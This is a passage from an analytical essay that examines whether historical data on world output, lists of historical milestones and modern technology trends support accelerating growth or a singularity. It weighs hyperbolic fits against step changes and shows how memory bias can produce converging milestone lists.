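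DeLong therefore produced two versions of his series. In some growth models, real output equals purchasing power multiplied by the number of kinds of goods. DeLong estimated that three quarters of world spending goes on goods that did not exist in 1800, so he multiplied growth since then by an additional factor of four, a choice he called somewhat arbitrary. He prefers this adjusted version. He named the unadjusted one "ex-Nordhaus", after the economist William Nordhaus, who had argued that standard measures badly understate growth. The table shows the average yearly growth of GWP implied by each version.

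| Period | Without the allowance for new goods | With the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| AD 1 to 1500 | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| 1500 to 1800 | 0.37% | 0.37% |
| 1800 to 1900 | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| 1900 to 2000 | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Total rise, 1800 to 2000 | 59-fold | 234-fold |

The allowance adds about 0.7 percentage points to growth in every year after 1800 and nothing before. Without it, the growth rate roughly triples at 1800 and later rises by a further factor of two and a half, whereas with it the rate rises fivefold at 1800 and then doubles. The allowance therefore turns part of a gradual acceleration into a jump, at a date that DeLong picked in advance.

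Roodman leaves out the allowance for new goods because goods also multiplied and improved between 800 and 1800, and he cannot say by how much. That seems right for the sake of consistency, but DeLong has a partial defence. New goods cannot always have added 0.7 points a year to growth, since over the fifteen centuries to 1500 that would have raised real income 30,000-fold, which implies that Roman incomes were too low to live on. The flow of valuable new goods must have sped up at some point, though the calculation doesn't show when.

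Economists can calculate the understatement directly for light. Nordhaus (1996), in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, estimated the price of light itself back to Babylonian times and compared it with a conventional price index. He found that the conventional index has understated growth in the output of light by a factor of between 900 and 1,600 since the beginning of the nineteenth century. That is about 3.5 percentage points a year, five times DeLong's allowance.

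Light is an extreme case, and bread has changed much less. But the example shows that output can be measured on a ratio scale only after someone chooses a price index, and that reasonable choices can differ enormously. In judging whether growth has accelerated, the size of the measurement error matters less than whether it has changed. Feldstein (2017), in *Underestimating the Real Growth of GDP, Personal Income and Productivity*, argues that official statistics still understate growth. If they have understated it by the same number of percentage points in every decade, correcting them raises every growth rate equally and doesn't change the differences between decades.

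### Random histories

Before Roodman, most researchers fitted a smooth hyperbola to population or output and treated the gaps between curve and data as errors. But a plague that shrinks the economy in 1350 also leaves fewer people to rebuild it in 1351. Roodman built such shocks into the growth process itself:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

Here Y is GWP. The first term is the feedback in which output helps produce more output, with B as the scale effect. The second term, with a negative δ, is depreciation. In the last term, dW is a random shock that arrives at every instant, and σ sets its strength. Roodman gave the random term this form for convenience, because replacing Y with Y^(−B) then yields an equation that financial economists already use and know how to solve. As a result, how randomness grows with the size of the economy cannot be estimated freely from the data.

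Roodman took Maddison's figures from the year 1 onwards, assumed subsistence at $400 in 10,000 BC, and filled the gaps by assuming that income rose in step with population. This method sometimes fails. Incomes in Europe probably rose after the Black Death, but in his series world income per head falls between 1300 and 1400. He gives the oldest observations a third of the weight of modern ones. The data stop at 2019 because he finished the paper in June 2020, though he didn't post it as a preprint until May 2026.

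Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from output in 2019, the median blow-up year is 2047, with a standard error of eight years. He had hoped that randomness would let output avoid infinity, but the probability that output never blows up from that starting point is about 10⁻⁶⁹.

The 10⁻⁶⁹ probability holds only if the equation is correct. Roodman notes that his simulations allow for bad luck and imprecise parameter estimates, but not for the possibility that the model is wrong. If there is even a one in a hundred chance that the equation stops applying this century, the 10⁻⁶⁹ figure is irrelevant to a forecast.

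The chance is probably much higher. If we ignore the shocks, a blow-up in 2047 with B at 0.55 requires output to have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019, but it had grown by only 3.7% a year since 2000.

Roodman tested the model in a similar way. For each date from 1600 on, he fitted it only to earlier data and simulated many paths forward. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the paths that started in 1700. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the model was by then fitted to data that included the fast growth up to the previous date. The four percentiles since 1990 were all low. If the model were right, the fourteen percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each would be independent of the last. The runs of high and low results suggest that the nineteenth century broke with the earlier pattern and that recent growth has been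 slower and steadier than the pattern implies.

Against this, Roodman can point out that actual GWP mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 paths simulated from 10,000 BC. But he fitted the model to that same history, and the paths spread out widely. Of the twenty he plotted, one explodes by 3000 BC and others have still not exploded by AD 5000.

The results also depend on where the data series starts. When Roodman fitted the model to the whole million years, it gave a 97.8% chance that output would never take off from its level in one million BC. When he fitted it to the series starting in 10,000 BC, take-off from that year's level was almost certain. Roodman suggests that our ancestors may have been lucky, and that only a species with such luck would be able to study its own economic growth. Alternatively, the model may leave out too much, such as the way population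 growth kept incomes near subsistence, and language, which may have changed how ideas spread some 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. He thinks the model is surely incomplete, and mildly prefers the shorter series.

### Three growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 2000) describes the same history as a series of periods with constant growth rates, instead of a hyperbola. In this model, a faster way of growing very rarely appears, small at first, and eventually determines the growth rate of the whole economy. Hanson fitted the model to DeLong's preferred series, with newer population estimates for the time before 10,000 BC.

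Simply adding up exponentials took four terms, one of which, with a doubling time of 58 years, seemed to be there only to smooth the passage from farming to industry. So Hanson combined the terms more flexibly. For an old mode x and a new mode y, total output is

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is the plain sum. When a is very large, output switches abruptly to the bigger term, and when a is close to zero the switch is extremely slow. Three modes were now enough:

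| Mode | Doubling time | Becomes the largest term | Power a of the transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 0.094 |

The three modes had an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004. Hanson's comparison is weaker evidence for the three modes than it appears, because they need eight adjustable numbers (three growth rates, three starting levels and two powers), while a hyperbola with a free exponent needs three. The series also includes DeLong's allowance for new goods, which raises growth abruptly in 1800 and so favours a model with jumps.

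Hanson's industrial "jump" is also very slow. In his formula, the growth rate moves from the old mode's rate to the new one's along an S-curve, and with *a* = 0.094 it takes about 430 years to go from 10% to 90% of the way. So for the centuries with the best data, his model of distinct modes describes gradual acceleration. It differs from a hyperbola mainly afterward, when growth levels off at 11.6% a year until another mode begins.

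The world economy has never grown that fast, and Britain grew by less than 1% a year when its Industrial Revolution began. Hanson's fit puts the midpoint of the transition in 2020, when world output should have been growing at about 5.7% a year, the average of the two modes' rates. Adding DeLong's 0.7 points to the actual 3.7% gives only 4.4%. Hanson's model and Roodman's thus both wrongly imply that growth kept speeding up in recent decades.

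Hanson tested his models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials then predicts a 35-fold rise in output over the twentieth century, close to the 37-fold rise in DeLong's series. His preferred three-mode version predicts only a 22-fold rise, because it places the midpoint of the industrial transition around 2060. The doubling time of the industrial mode hardly changes, at 6.4 years instead of 6.3. Hanson concluded that such models are better at estimating how fast a mode grows than when it arrives.

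### The scatter of blow-up dates

A hyperbola fitted to world output reaches infinity at a specific date, and researchers have obtained many such dates. Nielsen's fit to world GDP gave a date near 1979, while Johansen and Sornette got 2052, give or take ten years.

| Fit to world output | Blow-up date |
|---|---|
| Nielsen | about 1979 |
| Hanson's hyperbola, for comparison | 2004 |
| Roodman, DeLong's series from 10,000 BC to 2000 | 2022 |
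| Roodman, own series from 10,000 BC to 2000 | 2031 |
| Roodman, one million BC to 2019, one figure per decade after 1950 | 2041 |
| Roodman, preferred, 10,000 BC to 2019 | 2047 |
| Johansen and Sornette | 2052 ± 10 |
| Roodman, one million BC to 2019, yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |

The dates span 81 years, and three have already passed. The stated margins of error are around a decade, but they measure only how precisely the data determine one curve, assuming that curve is right. They leave out the uncertainty from the choice of data series, starting point and equation, which evidently matters more.

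Roodman's model, fitted to his own series from 10,000 BC, puts the blow-up in 2031 when the data end in 2000 and in 2047 when they end in 2019. The predicted date was therefore 31 years away in 2000 and still 28 years away in 2019.

The blow-up dates varied much more when Roodman applied the same model to other quantities. For world population, the median blow-up is in 2175. For income per head, both in the world and in France (his stand-in for the most advanced economies), the typical simulated path explodes by 6600 BC. Roodman had warned that the model suits output better than income per head, because income per head is a ratio, not something a society invests. Still, income per head is arguably closer to what people mean by technological progress. It stayed nearly flat for so long, and then rose so suddenly, that a model with one smooth feedback cannot reproduce it.

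All the fits have a positive B, so growth may still have accelerated. But these results mean that historical data cannot give a definite date for the singularity.

### Why so many histories look straight

The most persuasive picture of a hyperbolic past is a graph in Roodman's blog post. It plots output against the number of years remaining until 2047, with both axes logarithmic. The data lie close to a straight line from 10,000 BC to the present, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as "gentle ripples".

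A hyperbola with blow-up date T is a straight line on these axes, because

log y = constant − (1/B)·log(T − t)

The reverse does not follow, because the horizontal axis gives the 900 years from 1047 to 1947 the same width as the 90 years from 1947 to 2037. Compressing the long, slow part of history and stretching the recent, fast part tends to straighten any curve that stays flat for a long time and then climbs steeply near the chosen end date.

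Suppose output grows by a constant 0.05% a year from 10,000 BC to 1700 and by a constant 2% a year from then until 2020. This hypothetical history has one jump in its growth rate and no hyperbolic growth. If we plot output in 10,000 BC, AD 1, 1700, 1850, 1900, 1950, 2000 and 2020 against the years remaining until 2050, with both axes logarithmic, a straight line accounts for 96% of the variation. If we move the end date to 2100, it still accounts for 95%. A good straight-line fit on these axes is therefore weak evidence that growth was hyperbolic rather than a single jump, and it barely constrains the end date.

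Roodman took 2047 from the statistical model and then used it to draw the graph, so the graph's weakness does not affect his estimate of B. Hanson used the same kind of axes, counting years back from 2050, a date he called somewhat arbitrary. He also plotted growth rates against the level of output, which requires no end date. That graph looks much noisier, but it is fairer because the dispute is about how growth rates change.

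### One step or a rule

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel concluded that a one-off transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend. He also questioned Kremer's model, the theory behind the trend. The model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth when a key parameter is estimated from more recent data, and it probably overstates how much innovation contributed to growth before modern times.

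His positive case rests on how different the societies were. Foragers who keep moving can't accumulate much capital. Farming societies drew nearly all their energy from plants and animals, moved goods no faster than wind or animals could carry them, and did almost no organised research. Garfinkel also points to countries that stagnated under bad institutions and then grew very fast once the obstacle was gone. Premodern economies may have had many such obstacles. He cites one account, by the economic historian Robert Allen, in which a trade boom raised English wages, and high wages together with cheap coal made it profitable to build labour-saving machines.

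Christiano thought that a long list of causes counts against a sudden jump in growth. If half a dozen conditions matter and each changes at its own pace, growth should speed up gradually, so a jump requires some reason for them all to change together. Garfinkel answered that they did change within the same few centuries, whether or not anyone can explain why.

Christiano also objected to modelling history as a series of exponentials. Such a model has more adjustable numbers, so it should fit better even if it is false, and its better fit must be discounted. Three plain exponentials also fit the figures since 1500 terribly, and those are the best figures available.

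The sequence of doubling times supports him on the second point. His post *Hyperbolic growth* lists them for world output since the start of the Common Era, using DeLong's series without the allowance for new goods. The first doubling took about 1,000 years, and the next ones about 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The one after that took 20, and the latest has taken longer still. Output doubled six times between 1570 and 1975, and no doubling took longer than the one before, so if this was a step, it lasted four centuries.

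Garfinkel replied that there is no particular reason to expect a transition to look like a sum of exponentials, especially for the whole world, because countries industrialized at different times. This is fair, but it makes the step theory hard to refute. Roodman made the same complaint about most of the debate. If someone claims that output follows a certain curve plus an error, and the error can be whatever is left over, then any curve fits the data. The claim is testable only if they also specify how the errors behave, for example that each is independent of the last. Roodman specified this in his model and could therefore show where it fails, whereas Hanson reported average errors without such a specification.

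Roodman also replied that what matters is whether B exceeds 0, and his own estimate of 0.55 contradicts Kremer's formula but still produces the infinity. But his formal test only rejects a constant growth rate for all of history, which nobody in this dispute believes in. It does not compare the hyperbola with a single step. He has since said that growth may well speed up in episodes, and that these may all be in the past, though he knows of no simple equations that would generate them.

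Growth in jumps can also become infinite in finite time if the jumps follow a regular pattern. In Hanson's fit, output doubles about 246 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 144 times as fast under industry as under farming. Each mode dominates for a limited number of doublings. He inferred that the next mode might double output every two weeks or so. If it lasted for ten doublings, it would end after twenty weeks. If each later mode also lasted for ten doublings and was 144 times as fast as the one before, the second new mode would last less than a day, the third about ten minutes, and all the rest together a few seconds. Infinitely many modes would fit into a finite time, so Roodman counts a series of ever faster modes as another route to a singularity.

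The rule, however, comes from two transitions, plus a loose comparison with the growth of animal brains. Hanson thought it quite unreasonable to expect an infinite series, and wrote in the December 2000 revision that the pattern only "weakly suggests" one more mode within a century. Garfinkel's reading has a single step and so no rule to extend, which means it can't date another acceleration or rule one out. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. Christiano's view needs little more than that. He would assign a significant chance of further acceleration to each doubling of output, and a somewhat higher chance of stagnation now that growth has gone decades without speeding up.

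## Lists of historical milestones and the gaps between them

Some researchers measure progress by historical milestones rather than by estimates of world output. They list the most important events in history, perhaps from the first use of fire to the internet, and measure the time between consecutive events. Shrinking gaps suggest that progress is accelerating. If the gaps shrink in a regular pattern, one can calculate the date at which they would reach zero.

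The calculation resembles the one for Hanson's ever faster growth modes. If each gap is a fixed fraction r of the gap before it, then all the gaps after one of g years together last g·r/(1 − r) years, which is finite even though there are infinitely many of them. With r = ½, they last g years. *Mathematical modelling in Physics* (2025) presents a formula of this kind as a toy model and compares it to "arbitrary numerology which might be amusing but groundless", partly because nobody can show that a list includes every significant event.

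### Lists that converge on a date

In 1947 the French philosopher François Meyer picked four dates when human development took an upswing: 4500 BC, 550 BC, AD 1100 and AD 1750. Roodman considers him perhaps the first to propose such a law. The gaps are 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, so each is about 40% of the one before. If the series continued, it would end around 2170 or 2220, depending on which two consecutive gaps are used to calculate the ratio. Meyer explained the pattern with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, an explanation Roodman calls pseudoscientific.

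The astronomer Gerald Hawkins proposed a formula for "mindsteps", fundamental changes in human thinking, in which each gap is a quarter of the one before. Sandberg points out that it is based on five data points, which fall around 30,600 BC, 6100 BC, AD 11, 1543 and 1926. The series converges on 2053. The formula has three adjustable numbers (a starting date, a first gap and a ratio), so five dates are a weak test of it. It puts the next mindstep in 2021, and a supporter could count the recent arrival of capable AI as a success.

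The physicist Laurent Nottale and colleagues studied economic crises in Western civilisation since the Neolithic. According to *Scale relativity and fractal space-time* (2008), these converge on 2080, give or take 30 years, with the time left until then shrinking by a factor of 1.32 from one event to the next. The same work mentions that doubling the number of events replaces this factor with its square root. How fast the gaps shrink therefore depends partly on how many events the compiler counts.

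In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the AI researcher Schmidhuber started from an end date, 2040, and counted back in lifetimes of 80 years. He placed the spread of modern humans from Africa 512 lifetimes before 2040, bows and arrows 256 lifetimes before it, agriculture 128 and writing 64. The intervals keep halving, to one lifetime for the society that emerged after the Second World War and half a lifetime for the World Wide Web. The entries are broad, which makes them easy to match. The one for about 1400 includes both the Mongol empire, which was at its largest in the thirteenth century, and the Reformation, which began in 1517. Schmidhuber allows an error of little more than 10%, which is about 65 years for this entry, and both events fall outside that range. He tells readers to be skeptical of the list, because he was born in 1963, would like to witness 2040, and may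 be finding the patterns he wants.

### One set of dates, two futures

Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, tried to reduce personal bias by combining thirteen lists containing 302 dates in total. The lists included Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, timelines from a museum and an encyclopaedia, and a list by the Nobel-winning biochemist Paul Boyer. Modis sorted the dates into bins that get wider towards the past, each chosen to catch one cluster, and obtained 28 "canonical" milestones from the Big Bang to the internet. This procedure favours shrinking gaps, because if each bin yields one milestone and recent bins are narrower, recent milestones have to lie closer together.

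Modis then converted the gaps into complexity. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He assumed that all milestones are equally important, so the complexity each one adds is proportional to 1 divided by the gap that follows it. "Complexity" in this method is another name for the frequency of milestones, and it produces odd results. In the newer list in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025), the milestone that combines nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor came 46 years before the internet, and fire came 400,000 years before the emergence of *Homo sapiens*. The combined milestone therefore added about 8,700 times as much complexity as fire. Modis had expected the milestone after the internet to come in 2033. When he later decided that it had arrived in 2023 with AI, the gap shrank from 38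 years to 28 and the internet's contribution to complexity rose by more than a third.

In 2002 Modis fitted two curves to these values, plotting them against each milestone's position in the sequence instead of its date. In the exponential version, each gap is 47% of the one before, and all future milestones arrive within 26 years. Exponential growth per milestone is hyperbolic growth in calendar time, so the series has an end date. In the logistic version, the gaps shrink until about 1990 and then lengthen. That puts the present near the middle of the curve, and Modis inferred that the universe will last roughly another 15 billion years.

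Modis preferred the logistic curve, which had a confidence level of 70% against 30% for the exponential. These figures describe how well each curve fits within the margins of error, not the odds that it is right, and both fits are acceptable by the usual standards. The margins are least reliable for milestones of the past hundred years, where the curves diverge, because Modis often had only one date for such a milestone and assigned it the average error.

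The dispute between the exponential and logistic curves depends on the last gap in the list. The last four gaps are about 314, 125, 50 and 45 years. The first three shrink as the exponential curve requires, but the fourth should have been about 24 years. Adding a milestone around 1970, such as the microprocessor, would bring the series much closer to the exponential curve, and leaving it out makes the logistic curve look better. Most of the thirteen lists don't help decide between the curves, because only Sagan's and Modis's own covered the twentieth century.

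Kurzweil used the same milestones, except the Big Bang, in a chart in *The Singularity Is Near*. He plotted the gap after each event against the event's age on logarithmic axes and got a nearly straight line, with no sign that the acceleration was ending. Sandberg reports that Kurzweil concluded from the data that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade. The recent milestones show a much slower increase. The gap after the Industrial Revolution was 125 years and the gap after 1950 was 45 years, so the rate rose less than threefold in 175 years, or one doubling in about 120 years.

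In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2005) accused Kurzweil of "para-science" that neglects natural laws, careful checking of data and estimates of uncertainty. Some of this criticism applies to Modis as well as Kurzweil. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* makes the fairer point that the data could show either the first half of a logistic curve or a run-up to a singularity.

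Twenty years later, in an update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis checked the forecasts. The exponential curve had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he saw none. But someone who counted the smartphone in 2007, gene editing with CRISPR in 2012 and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 could call the forecast a success. When Modis later added AI as a milestone, it came 28 years after the previous one, compared with the 13 years predicted by the exponential curve and the 38 predicted by the logistic. That gap was shorter than the one before it, so by his own count milestones were still getting closer together. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) expects the next cluster around 2050 and longer gaps after that.

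### Panov's list and a turning point

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a similar list at almost the same time, without knowing of Modis's. It has 20 transitions, from the origin of life 4 billion years ago to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991, and Panov calculated that they converge on 2004. Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, fitted one equation to both lists. With y as the number of milestones per year (1 divided by the gap) and t as the date, the best fits are

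y = 2.054/(2029 − t)^1.003 for the Modis–Kurzweil list

y = 1.886/(2027 − t)^1.01 for Panov's list

Both hyperbolic fits have an R² of 0.999, while an exponential in calendar time gives only 0.28 for the first list. Kurzweil called the pattern exponential, but the curve he drew was a hyperbola.

Korotayev at first seriously doubted how both men chose, described and dated their events, but the agreement changed his mind. The two lists share no sources, and only one milestone, the origin of life, has roughly the same name and date in both. The exponents are also close to the one in von Foerster's population equation, which predicts an infinite population in 2026. Korotayev admits that the match between the dates involves a lot of coincidence.

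He does not expect a singularity at the end of the decade. World population stopped following its hyperbola in the early 1970s, about half a century before the calculated date, and he thinks the pace of global change has begun to slow in the same way. He therefore reads the convergence date as a turning point, after which change slows in the long run. This is a sensible way to read a hyperbola that cannot continue, but the fitted curve has no turning point and rises all the way to its end date, so the evidence for slowing has to come from elsewhere.

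| List | Published | Entries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer | 1947 | 4 | 2170 to 2220, if one continues the series |
| Nottale and colleagues | 2001 | – | 2080 ± 30 |
| Modis | 2002 | 28 | fastest change around 1990 |
| Hawkins | 2002 | 5 | 2053 |
| Panov | 2003 to 2005 | 20 | 2004 (Panov), 2027 (Korotayev) |
| Kurzweil, from Modis's dates | 2005 | 27 | acceleration with no near end (Kurzweil), 2029 (Korotayev) |
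| Schmidhuber | 2006 | 12 | 2040, chosen in advance |

### What forgetting would produce

People remember the recent past better than the distant past, and this alone could produce the pattern. Sandberg notes that more data survive from recent times and that recent events may seem more dramatic. Schmidhuber suggests that both individual memory and history books give each period as much space as the one before it, although the earlier period is twice as long. The number of remembered events per year is then inversely proportional to how long ago they happened.

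To see what such a list looks like, let a be the age of an event when someone compiles the list, and let the density of listed events be k/a per year. The number of events between an older age a₁ and a younger age a₂ is the integral of k/a, which is

k·ln(a₁/a₂)

The next event after the one at a₁ comes when this number reaches 1, so its age is a₁·e^(−1/k). The gap between them is

gap = c·a₁, where c = 1 − e^(−1/k)

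Every gap is the same fraction c of the event's age, so log(gap) = log(age) + log(c), which is a straight line with a slope of 1 on Kurzweil's axes. Each age is also a fixed fraction of the previous one, so the ages shrink toward zero, and age zero is the year someone made the list.

For example, suppose each event on a list is half as old as the one before, so k is about 1.44. The table shows a list made in 1500 and another made in 2000 under this rule.

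| Age when listed, in years | 1,600 | 800 | 400 | 200 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List made in 1500 | 100 BC | 700 | 1100 | 1300 | 1400 | 1450 | 1475 |
| List made in 2000 | 400 | 1200 | 1600 | 1800 | 1900 | 1950 | 1975 |

The gaps between events are the same in both lists, but the first list converges on 1500 and the second on 2000. The earlier historian lists four events between 1300 and 1475, a period from which the later historian includes none. Neither list shows how fast history was moving.

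Korotayev's equations have the form that the 1/age rule predicts. In his notation, the rule is y = (1/c)/(T − t), where T is the year of the list. The exponent of (T − t) is exactly 1, and the constant 1/c is 2 if the ages halve. Korotayev found exponents of 1.003 and 1.01 and constants of 2.05 and 1.89. He describes the pattern as a tenfold rise in the rate for every tenfold fall in the time before the present, which is equivalent to the 1/age rule.

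His dates, 2029 and 2027, are about 25 years after the lists were compiled, but the fits barely constrain them. Setting the date for the Modis–Kurzweil list at 2000, the year from which Modis counts, lowers R² only from 0.9989 to about 0.9986, and with 2100 it is still at least 0.998. A century changes the ages of the 19 oldest milestones by less than 1%, so only the last eight have much influence on the date. Compilers may also hesitate to call very recent events historic, which would lengthen the last gaps and push the date into the future. Panov's own method put the date for his list at 2004, within a year or so of when he made it.

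The high R² is also less impressive than it seems, for the same reason as in the log-log plots of world output. The ages run from about fifty years to ten billion, and the gap after an event can never be longer than the event's age, because the next event on the list has already happened. Any list with two or three entries for every tenfold step in age will therefore lie close to a straight line. Modis's 2025 list moved the domestication of fire from 325,000 to 700,000 years ago and the emergence of *Homo sapiens* from 555,000 to 300,000, which reversed their order, but the results largely agreed with those from his 2002 list.

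### Comparing lists from different centuries

Comparing lists compiled in different centuries could show whether milestones seem to come faster because progress is accelerating or because people forget older events. If the gaps between milestones are shrinking toward a particular date, lists from 1500, 1700 and 1900 should all converge on it, whereas forgetting should make each list converge on roughly the year it was compiled. One could also check whether later compilers include fewer events from a fixed period, such as the fifteenth century. Old encyclopaedias and chronicles of world history would be good sources, since their compilers were not trying to show that a technological singularity was near.

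Nobody seems to have made this comparison systematically. Schmidhuber imagines a historian in 1525 who notices that Western printing arrived around 1444, Europeans reached America 48 years later and the Reformation began 24 years after that. If the gaps keep halving, the series converges on 1540. Other events that seemed equally important at the time but are now mostly forgotten would have strengthened the pattern.

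The few real forecasts from before 2000 give mixed evidence. In 1909, Henry Adams calculated a date of 2025, which is close to the modern results. But Korotayev notes that another version of Adams's calculation gave 1921, only twelve years ahead, as we would expect if forgetting caused the pattern. Meyer's series ends more than two centuries after he wrote, which does not fit the simple 1/age rule. But he used only four dates, and the latest was already almost 200 years old.

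### Agreement between lists and physical measures

Korotayev's main defence is that two people using different sources reached nearly the same equation. This is good evidence that neither man arranged his dates to get a particular curve. It is much weaker evidence against a bias from forgetting older events, because both men compiled their lists around 2000 from modern books, and a shared bias would make their results agree. Schmidhuber makes the same objection to Kurzweil's use of several historians, who were all contemporaries.

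The lists that Modis combined are also not fully independent. He admits that the other twelve influenced his own, which supplied many of the twentieth-century milestones. For the 2025 version he wrote to more than 100 Nobel laureates, but the named scientists who contributed new events saw an existing list and suggested one or two additions each. Another 25 milestones came from ChatGPT, which was trained on much the same modern writing, and Modis checked and edited them. In 2002, as an outside check, he had fitted his curve to 13 evolutionary transitions chosen by Richard Coren. The midpoint was 1860 instead of 1990, which Modis called "exceptionally good agreement" but also fortuitous.

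Modis concedes that forgetting "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern", and recalls a woman telling him that Facebook was as important as the internet. He replies that people do not forget the most important milestones, and that his fits depend mostly on events since the Renaissance, which are too recent for any to have been forgotten. He adds that people recognised most recent milestones at once. This addresses the worry that compilers miss great events, but overrating recent events is just as harmful. If people in 2000 rated the internet too highly, as Modis suspects people do with Facebook, the last gaps are too short. Five centuries are also long enough for the bias to have an effect, since the imaginary historian of 1525 needed only eighty years.

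Some evidence suggests that not every list has to speed up. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, describes how cosmic evolution slowed for a few billion years after the Big Bang. Modis's series, as given in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), covers most of this phase with its first entry, "Big Bang and associated processes". If he had listed those processes separately, his series would have begun with milestones that grew further apart.

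A physical measure would avoid having to judge importance. Chaisson's energy rate density, the flow of energy through a system per unit of mass, has a unit and a true zero. In the volume edited by Eden and colleagues, he reports that human brains, societies and technical devices now have comparable values and are the most complex systems on Earth. He thinks a wealth of data supports accelerating change, but considers the approaching singularity no more significant than many earlier ones.

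Energy rate density, the energy flowing through a system per unit of mass, removes the assumption that all milestones are equally important, since physicists can calculate it for a star or a society. Someone still has to choose which systems represent each age and when each began, so a curve through galaxies, plants, brains and societies still depends on selected events. The measure also captures only part of technology. If engineers build a computer that does the same work with the same mass and a tenth of the electricity, they have made progress, but its energy rate density is 90% lower.

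Robert Aunger, whose work Sandberg summarises, listed points in history at which new ways of controlling energy flows emerged. He found that energy flow density rose while the gaps between these transitions shrank according to a power law. He expected another transition to start around 2010 and to last 20 to 25 years. But the transitions themselves had stopped getting shorter about a century earlier, and Aunger concluded that this rules out a technological singularity.

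## Modern technology: performance, research effort and productivity

Researchers can record the price of a computer chip or the maize yield of an acre without judging how important an event was. Modern data on technology also come from measurements made at the time, unlike estimates of ancient population and output. But most of the series cover only a few decades, and a slowly rising growth rate is hard to distinguish from a constant one over so short a period.

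### Performance trends

The best-known trend is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later ran the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years. Chips then kept roughly to the two-year pace, or about 41% growth a year, for nearly half a century. The number of transistors added each year increased enormously over that period, but the percentage growth rate did not rise.

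To find out how common such trends are, Farmer and Lafond (2015, *How predictable is technological progress?*) collected cost records for 66 technologies in chemicals, energy, computer hardware, consumer goods, food and genomics. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount and dropped 13, including crude oil, petrol, maize and nuclear electricity. Among the 53, costs fell by about 57% a year for DNA sequencing, 39% for transistors and 2% for milk.

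In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, changes every year by a fixed amount μ plus a random shock n:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

The shocks are permanent, so a bad year raises the whole later path of costs. Farmer and Lafond tested the model by making forecasts from past dates. They estimated μ from the five most recent yearly changes, forecast costs up to twenty years ahead and compared more than 6,000 such forecasts with actual costs. The errors grew with the length of the forecast about as the model predicts, once they allowed for some correlation between one year's shock and the next. The model also forecast better than the usual method of fitting a straight line to the logarithms of cost, especially over short periods.

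The steady exponential with accumulating noise therefore beat its rivals, but most of them also keep the average rate of improvement constant. Forecast errors would probably have grown faster with time if μ had wandered a lot, which is some indirect evidence against changing rates. A slow, steady rise in the rate is much harder to rule out. The cost of computer memory (DRAM), for example, fell by an average of 0.45 log points a year over 37 years, with typical yearly shocks of 0.38. The averages for the two halves of the series would have to differ by about 0.25 to be statistically distinguishable, as they would if memory went from getting 28% cheaper each year to getting 44% cheaper. Kurzweil's doubling times for computing imply that the growth rate rises by only about 1.2% a year, or by a quarter from one half of the series to the other, which is too small a change to detect in data this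 noisy.

Some trends are also less steady than they look. Solar power is a favourite example of exponential progress, but its price has fallen more slowly since 1980 than it did before. Farmer and Lafond report that a watt of solar capacity became about 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013, after inflation, and that the price has fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. For both figures to hold, it must have fallen by about 17% a year before 1980.

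*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) uses much longer series, but only for one family of technologies. Three of its six measures are how much information a device can store in a given volume, how fast a cable carries information and how fast a machine calculates. The other three are the same quantities per dollar. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century, when people stored data on punch cards and calculated with mechanical devices. Each series includes only results that set a new record.

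They fitted a curve in which y^λ changes linearly over time. This is the hyperbolic equation from the growth models, with λ equal to −B, and it becomes an ordinary exponential at λ = 0. In all six series λ was significantly below zero, so doubling times had shrunk and the fitted curve had a blow-up date, although the dates were too uncertain to be useful.

Nagy and colleagues then tried Kurzweil's double exponential and a two-piece curve, made of two ordinary exponentials joined at a date chosen by the fitting procedure. The two-piece curve amounts to a single jump in the growth rate. After a penalty for its extra parameters, it fit better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, while the double exponential fit worse than the hyperbola in four. The differences were too small to establish which curve was best. The data rule out only a single constant growth rate for the whole period.

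The history of world output leaves open the same choice between a curve and a step, though with far worse data. Nordhaus argued in 2007 that computing speed broke from its earlier trend around the Second World War, when electronics arrived. Nagy and colleagues distrust this kind of interpretation, because anyone who allows two trends has no reason to exclude a third. That is a fair objection to using the two-piece curve for forecasts, but it doesn't show that the rate was still rising after the break, as the case for accelerating progress requires.

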